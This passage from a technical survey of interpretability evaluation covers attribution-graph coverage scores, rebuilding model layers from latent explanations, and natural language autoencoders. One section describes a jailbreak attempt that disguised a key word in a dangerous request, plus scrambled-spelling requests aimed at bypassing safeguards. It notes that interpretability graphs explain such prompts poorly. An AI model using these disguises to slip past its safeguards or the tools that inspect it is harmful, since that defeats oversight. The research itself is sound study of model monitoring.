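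Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 70% of its input from a token and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the latent by 0.8, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7)/1.8, or 76%. An error near the end of a path lowers the replacement score for everything before it, while completeness counts each step separately.

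Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

The cross-layer transcoder probably scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If every step keeps a share equal to the completeness score, the cross-layer paths keep $0.80^{2.3}=0.60$ and the per-layer paths keep $0.78^{3.7}=0.40$, close to the actual replacement scores. This calculation is rough and combines two prompts. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can leave out steps that the model takes. In one per-layer graph, latents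 for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

The graphs that people read cover less, because Ameisen and colleagues prune the less influential nodes and count the pruned nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes, 0.70 for one of 55 nodes, and 0.58 for one of 27 nodes.

In *Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak* (April 2025), Chen and Lindsey describe a refusal that an attribution graph failed to explain. A user disguised a key word in a request for dangerous instructions, and Claude refused. In the graph, a latent for the dangerous topic promoted latents for harmful requests. But the topic latent fired more strongly on a harmless question that Claude was willing to answer, so it could not by itself explain the refusal. Tracing back from the earliest harmful-request latents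 led mostly to error nodes, apart from this topic latent.

The graph was still useful. It gave little weight to the verb that made the request dangerous, which correctly suggested that the model would also refuse a harmless request with the same disguise. Ameisen and colleagues found a worse case, in which a harmful request used scrambled spelling and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. They think the transcoder probably reconstructs such unusual text badly. If so, average scores on ordinary text overstate how much a graph covers on the odd prompts people use to bypass a model's safeguards.

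### Coverage without understanding

Replacement and completeness scores measure how much influence passes through latents, whether or not anyone understands those latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows this with graphs made from a model's own MLP neurons. The full set of neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because it reproduces the MLP block exactly. Many of these neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated text, so the perfect score doesn't mean that the block is fully understood.

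A fair comparison has to limit the number of active units. With 10 to 100 units active, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, which compares four transcoder designs on 100 prompts, a JumpReLU transcoder had the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. The paper attributes this to the transcoder's 452 active latents per token, compared with 360 for the proposed design. Scores also vary with the prompts. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rose as conversations went from two turns to six, but the study does not establish why.

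A graph with perfect scores would still leave out part of the model. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that fires after "(b)" when that option is correct, but it did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The missing step is not an error node, so it lowers neither score.

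A high score also doesn't guarantee that the transcoder works the way the model does. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents in the original model on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same small changes to the original model and to its replacement. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but became less similar over further layers.

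One could measure how much of the model is understood by treating every uninterpretable latent as an error node and recomputing the replacement score. The result could be much lower than the weighted scores for single layers suggest. Suppose a path from a token to the output passes through two latents, and 80% of the input at each of its three connections comes from non-error nodes. The replacement score is then 0.8³, or 51%. If interpretable latents carry 80% of the influence at each of the two latent steps, someone can follow 0.51 × 0.8², or 33%, of the influence from start to finish.

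*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses scores close to this. Its method sorts influential latents into groups that each represent a concept, and its versions of replacement and completeness count only influence that passes through grouped latents. A latent outside every group lowers the score much as an error node does. How informative these scores are still depends on whether the groups are right, because a mislabeled latent counts as much as a correctly labeled one.

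## Rebuilding part of the model from the explanations

A wrong label affects a dictionary's score only if the label is used in the computation. Researchers can use the explanations in place of the dictionary's encoder to compute the latents' activations. If the explanations are accurate, the model should predict text about as well as before, and any rise in its loss shows how much their errors matter.

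### Replacing activations with simulated values

The test has four steps.

1. For every latent and every token in a passage, a simulator predicts the activation from the latent's explanation and the text.
2. The dictionary's decoder turns these predictions, $s_i$, into a vector, $\hat{x}_{\mathrm{sim}}=b_{\mathrm{dec}}+\sum_i s_i\,d_i$.
3. The researchers insert this vector into the model in place of the original activation.
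4. They measure the model's new loss, $L_{\mathrm{sim}}$.

The same baseline as for loss recovered puts the result on a scale:

$$1-\frac{L_{\mathrm{sim}}-L}{L_{\mathrm{zero}}-L}$$

A simulation scores 1 if it leaves the model's loss unchanged, 0 if it raises the loss as much as zeroing the layer does, and below 0 if it raises the loss more. In practice, the highest possible score is the dictionary's own loss recovered, because the simulation still uses the dictionary's decoder.

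This test doesn't require anyone to choose weights, because a bad explanation causes errors on more tokens if the latent fires often, moves the activation further if the latent is large, and changes the predictions more if the latent is influential. All the latents also act together, so the score includes the redundancy and cancellation that make single ablations misleading. Gao and colleagues recommend the test because it combines loss recovered, which can be high even when nobody understands the latents, with explanation scores, which can be high even when the latents account for little of the model.

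Rare latents still matter in a way they don't under frequency weighting. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 1,000, and its explanation correctly predicts half of these firings but also predicts a firing on 1% of the other tokens. Over 100,000 tokens, the simulation misses 50 firings and adds 999 false ones. Simulating a rare latent from a loose explanation can therefore do more damage than leaving it out.

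The test is expensive. Bricken and colleagues proposed it in 2023 and estimated the cost of a naive version, which runs the simulator once for each latent at each token. With 100,000 latents, one passage of 4,096 tokens requires about 410 million predictions. This would have cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices, and a reliable estimate of the loss needs many passages. They also suggested measuring how much each latent contributes to the loss by itself and how much of that contribution its explanation recovers. This could be cheaper, but it would again require dividing a joint effect among latents.

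### N-gram explanations in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues avoided most of the computation by replacing English explanations with an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that describes a latent by short sequences of tokens (n-grams) that can contain wildcards. The method takes a text on which the latent fires and finds the shortest ending that still makes it fire at least half as strongly as on the full text. It then replaces tokens in this ending with padding, and any position where the latent still fires becomes a wildcard. For example, a latent that fires on the year in "in March 2019" and "in June 2019" might get the pattern "in [any token] 2019".

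A computer can check such patterns without running a language model, so simulating a whole dictionary takes little compute. But the patterns can't express a topic or a tone, and their quality varies widely. Gao and colleagues show one latent for which 97% of the firings its pattern predicted were real, and the pattern predicted 56% of all the latent's firings. For another latent, the figures were 6% and 5%.

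Each pattern gives a simulated value $s$, which Gao and colleagues multiplied by a constant before decoding. With $a$ for the true activation, the constant that minimises the squared error $\mathbb{E}[(a-cs)^2]$ is

$$c=\frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

Suppose a pattern matches 100 tokens, and the latent fires with strength 10 on 20 of them and nowhere else. If $s$ is 1 on every match, then $c=200/100=2$. The table compares the total squared error for three simulated strengths.

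| Simulated strength on each match | Error on the 20 firings | Error on the 80 false matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,280 | 320 | 1,600 |

Predicting the full strength gives four times the squared error of predicting zero, while the rescaled prediction does slightly better than zero. On the tokens used to fit $c$, rescaling can never make a latent's squared error higher than predicting zero would, because $c$ can itself fall to zero. A poor explanation then contributes almost nothing instead of adding error.

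At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the simulated latents explained more of the model than bigrams alone did. Bigrams are a weak baseline because they predict each token only from the one before it. The comparison between dictionaries is more informative, and there the simulated loss was lower for dictionaries with more latents and fewer active on each token. With the real activations, more active latents improve reconstruction, so a dictionary can do better on this test despite reconstructing worse if its latents are easier to describe. Using simple patterns as explanations probably strengthens this effect, because they suit narrow latents that respond to particular words.

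### Rewriting one layer of Pythia-160M in English

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the test with English explanations. They trained a transcoder for the MLP block in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and exactly 32 active on each token. An automated pipeline wrote a one-sentence explanation for each latent.

The simulator was Llama 3 8B Instruct. It read an explanation and a passage with the last token marked, and rated from 0 to 9 how well that token fitted the explanation. Paulo and Belrose averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the simulator gave it. They did this for every latent on one token from each of 10,000 prompts, which required 327 million predictions.

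The raw ratings were too high, often by orders of magnitude. Paulo and Belrose corrected them with quantile normalisation, which replaces each simulated value with the true activation at the same rank in the latent's distribution. If a latent really fires on 0.1% of tokens, only the top 0.1% of its simulated values stay above zero. They then kept the 32 largest values on each token, as the transcoder does.

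To put the losses on a familiar scale, they compared them with those of earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through training.

| Sixth-layer MLP block | Share of Pythia's training data that gives a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% |
| Transcoder with all latents simulated | 10–15% |
| Output set to zero | Similar to the row above |
| All latents simulated, without normalisation | Almost none |

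Full replacement therefore did about as badly as removing the block, scoring roughly 0 on the scale above. Paulo and Belrose got similar results with an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer.

They also simulated only some of the transcoder's latents and left the rest at their real activations. Simulating the latents with the best detection scores gave a slightly lower loss than setting the same share of the transcoder to zero, but simulating randomly chosen latents was worse than zeroing. Without normalisation, the explanations were too imprecise to replace even 20% of the latents while preserving the model's performance.

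A good result would be hard to detect in this setup because one MLP block is a small part of the model, and the transcoder already causes much of the drop in performance before any simulation. The transcoder also has a skip connection, which adds a linear function of the block's input to the transcoder's output. The simulator replaces only the encoder, so the explanations don't have to account for what passes through this connection.

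Normalisation was also imprecise. Paulo and Belrose estimated the true distribution of each latent from 10 million tokens but the simulated one from only 10,000. An average latent fires on about ten tokens in 10,000, so its cutoff depends on very few cases. When they took the true distribution from the evaluation prompts instead, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. They expect a similar gain from 100,000 simulated samples, which they did not have the resources to collect. However, some of the improvement may come from using information about how often each latent fires on the evaluation prompts. If a latent never fires there, normalisation sets all its simulated values to zero and removes every false firing, regardless of its explanation.

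Normalisation may also be the wrong correction for poor explanations. Suppose a latent always fires with the same strength, on a share $p$ of tokens, and a fraction $q$ of its normalised simulated firings are correct. The simulation fires as often as the latent does, so it misses $p(1-q)$ of tokens and adds as many false firings. In units of the squared strength, the average errors are:

- **Normalised simulation:** $2p(1-q)$
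- **Silence:** $p$
- **Rescaled simulation,** as in Gao and colleagues' method: $p(1-q^2)$

Normalised simulation beats silence only if more than half of its firings are correct. When a fifth are correct ($q=0.2$), its squared error is 1.6 times that of silence, while the rescaled version's is 0.96 times. Squared error is not the model's loss, and Paulo and Belrose did not try rescaling. But a score near 0 could still mean that the explanations contain some useful information that is lost in the correction.

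### False positives in a wide dictionary

Paulo and Belrose attribute the result mainly to explanations that are not specific enough. With 32,768 latents and a specificity of 99%, the simulator would wrongly activate about 327 latents on each token, ten times as many as really fire. They observed a specificity of only about 80%. The table gives the expected number of false positives per token for this transcoder and for the Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,000 latents that EleutherAI tested.

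| Specificity | Pythia transcoder (32 active) | Gemma dictionary (about 50 active) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 26,200 |
| 90% | 3,274 | 13,100 |
| 99% | 327 | 1,310 |
| 99.9% | 33 | 131 |
| 99.99% | 3 | 13 |

False positives will outnumber the active latents unless the false-positive rate is at most about L0 divided by the number of latents, which is 0.1% for the Pythia transcoder and 0.04% for the Gemma dictionary. Doubling the width at the same L0 halves this limit. A wider dictionary may have narrower latents that are easier to describe precisely, but their explanations also have to be more precise.

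Detection scores don't reveal this problem because they give active and inactive examples equal weight. A simulator with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% has a high balanced accuracy of 0.895. In the Pythia transcoder, it would correctly identify about 26 of the 32 active latents but wrongly predict that 327 inactive ones fire, so only 7% of its predicted firings would be correct. In Paulo and Belrose's study, detection and fuzzing scores predicted which explanations had higher sensitivity and specificity. The scores are therefore useful for ranking explanations, but a high score doesn't mean that an explanation is accurate enough to rebuild part of the model from.

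Paulo and Belrose found that the simulation was not specific enough before normalisation. Normalisation removes many false positives, but it also removes correct predictions, and they found that the simulation was then not sensitive enough.

### Simulation accuracy in Gemma 2 9B

EleutherAI tested separately whether explanations identify the active latents, the inactive latents and the strength of each activation. It gave Llama 3.1 8B passages of 32 tokens and had it predict whether latents were active on the last token. To save computation, EleutherAI tested all the active latents but only 1,000 random inactive ones.

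| Explanations and simulator | Average sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| From the strongest firings, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| From the whole range of firings, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Same, with the larger Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Same as the second row, plus each explanation's fuzzing score | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| From the strongest firings, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.82 |

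The AUC is the chance that the simulator rates a random active latent above a random inactive one. A value of 0.82 is far better than the 0.5 from guessing, so the explanations contain information about when latents fire. But on average, 18% of inactive latents still outrank an active one, which is about 24,000 latents in a dictionary of 131,000, when only 50 should be active.

The same problem appears at different cutoffs. When the simulator counted latents as active at a probability of 50% or more, it selected about 9,000 and found 40% of the active ones. With a cutoff of 99.9%, it still selected about 170, which hardly ever included an active latent. EleutherAI estimates that specificity has to rise from about 90% to between 99.9% and 99.99%.

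Some false positives might do little harm if the simulator picked latents with nearly the same decoder directions as the active ones. EleutherAI checked this by pairing predicted latents with active ones to maximize the average cosine similarity within pairs. Even with this generous pairing, the predictions were not noticeably closer to the active latents than their accuracy would suggest, so near misses don't seem to account for most of the errors.

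The simulator was also bad at predicting activation strength. Even when EleutherAI asked only about latents that were active, the correlation between predicted and true strength was 0.16 to 0.21. The explanations of two latents can be equally good at predicting when each one fires without showing which fires more strongly.

In an easier version of the test, EleutherAI used the simulator only to choose among the latents that were actually active, and gave the chosen ones their real activations. This removed false positives and errors in activation strength. The simulator identified strong firings more often than weak ones, which helped because the strongest latents account for most of the effect on predictions. EleutherAI thinks the identified latents may be enough to produce coherent text, even with more than half of the active ones missing. But the results varied widely, and when the simulator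 missed some of the strongest latents, the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions could exceed 10 nats.

### Keeping only the explained latents on one task

Another way to avoid errors in simulation is to keep the real activations and remove the latents that nobody can explain. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for a task in which GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They trained dictionaries on the activations of the attention heads that earlier research had identified as producing the answer.

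Their explanations were properties of the prompt, such as "the recipient is Mary", "the repeated name comes first" or membership of a small group of names. They scored each explanation with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the property holds) with recall (the share of prompts with the property on which the latent fires):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

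To test whether the explained latents are sufficient, they subtracted from each activation the contribution of every latent whose best explanation scored below a threshold, then measured how much the model still preferred the right name over the wrong one. To test whether the explained latents are necessary, they subtracted the explained latents' contributions instead and compared the damage with that from replacing the whole activation with its mean.

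In dictionaries trained on prompts for this task, keeping the latents with an F1 score of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. So on this task, latents with simple explanations carry much of the information the model uses. But the threshold is lenient, since a latent that fires on every "Mary" prompt would pass even if 57% of its firings were on other prompts. The model also receives these latents' real activations, including any firings their explanations don't cover. And the researchers subtract latents from the original activation, so the dictionary's reconstruction error stays in the model during the sufficiency test.

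Makelov and colleagues also found latents that fail the test even though the model uses what they represent. In one attention head, the dictionary split the order of the two names into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear meaning. In the same head, both names affected the answer, but the dictionary learned clear latents for the recipient's name and few for the repeated name. Removing the unexplained latents would therefore remove information that a person could easily describe.

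As a reference, they built dictionaries directly from the explanations. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the average on all prompts. The reconstruction of an activation is

$$\hat{x}=\bar{x}+u_{\text{recipient}}+u_{\text{repeated name}}+u_{\text{order}}$$

Computing this reconstruction requires only three facts about the prompt, not its activations. These reconstructions preserved the model's performance on the task better than the learned dictionaries did. When Makelov and colleagues swapped one vector for another to change a name or the order, the model gave the same answer as it did with the corresponding real activations more than 80% of the time.

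This is the clearest success in rebuilding part of a model from explanations alone. It works because the prompts vary in only a few ways and earlier work had shown which of those matter. The result also depends on which facts are chosen. Labelling the names as first, second and third gave a poor approximation, but combining each name with its position gave nearly the same reconstructions as the original three facts. Nobody has a comparable list of facts for ordinary text.

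### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders drop the list and describe each activation as a whole. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a model called the verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description, and its reconstruction is scored by variance explained.

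The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation, after which the reconstructions explain about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. They then train the two models together. The reconstructor learns to reduce its squared error, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor do so. After this joint training, the reconstructions explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance for three Claude models.

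That is a much better result than simulated latents have given, but the task is different. A latent's explanation is fixed in advance, and the simulator has to predict from the text when the latent fires. The verbaliser sees the activation before describing it, so its score measures how much of an activation a description can convey to the reconstructor, not whether people can predict activations from a fixed set of explanations. Describing an activation also takes much less computation than simulating 100,000 latents at every token, though training takes a lot. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

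Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign that the reconstructor reads a hidden code in the descriptions. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly. Edited descriptions can also be used to steer the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the words to suit "mouse", reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

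The descriptions also contain many false statements, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. One description correctly said that a text was about Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the text did not mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), in the descriptions for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Training raised the variance explained but did not make false claims less common. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

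*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. It trains two autoencoders on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries Claude deliberately made false.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained before reinforcement learning | Variance explained after | Share of claims judged true after |
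|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructs activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims about the text are wrong. One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained using only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which concerns that token, reached 0.67. False claims may also help if they vary consistently with the text. If "Portuguese fishing villages" appears in the description whenever the text is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for.

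These experiments used a fairly small model, and the autoencoders produced many more false claims than the one for Opus 4.6. The experiments still show that variance explained doesn't measure how much of an activation people understand, because a reader who believed the second autoencoder's explanations would be wrong about almost everything.

Variance explained also doesn't measure how well the model would work with the reconstructed activations. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* extended the method from a single activation to the total change that all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B make to the residual stream. Descriptions of this change explained 50% of its variance. When Hao rebuilt the final activations from the descriptions, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 29.5% of examples, and the KL divergence was 2.2 nats. In a sample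 of 100 descriptions, 20 were both plausible in context and right about which tokens the layers made more or less likely. This was a first attempt on a very small model, but checking whether the rebuilt model makes the same predictions is a stricter test than variance explained.

### Locating the cause of a failure

When simulated latents fail to replace real ones, the problem may be in the latents, the written explanations or the simulator. A latent may respond to a mixture of unrelated texts, so no short description fits it. It may have a clear meaning that the explainer described too broadly, as in the "don't stop" example. Or the explanation may be accurate, but the simulator may misapply it or give badly calibrated probabilities.

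EleutherAI's results show that the latents are only part of the problem. With the same latents and the same simulator, explanations written from the whole range of firings raised sensitivity from 0.34 to 0.42. Giving the simulator each explanation's fuzzing score raised it further to 0.58, with no change to the latents or the explanations. The simulator probably used the score to gauge how reliable each explanation was. Using a larger model as the simulator gained only 2 percentage points. Both simulators date from 2024 and much stronger models now exist, so these figures are not a limit on what the explanations could support.

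Researchers could separate the causes further by changing one part at a time. If a stronger simulator does much better with the same explanations, the old simulator caused the failures. If the same simulator does better when it is given example snippets instead of a one-sentence explanation, the explanation left something out. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing explanations from pairs of very similar latents, so that the explainer has to state what distinguishes them. Only failures that persist after such changes would be good evidence against the latents themselves.

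A successful replacement would also need careful interpretation, because the simulator reads the text and can perform much of the layer's computation itself. Suppose a latent's explanation is "places where a French word is likely to come next". A simulator can apply this only by predicting French text, which may be the ability the researchers wanted to explain. The rewritten layer would then work, but part of its computation would have moved into another language model that nobody has interpreted.
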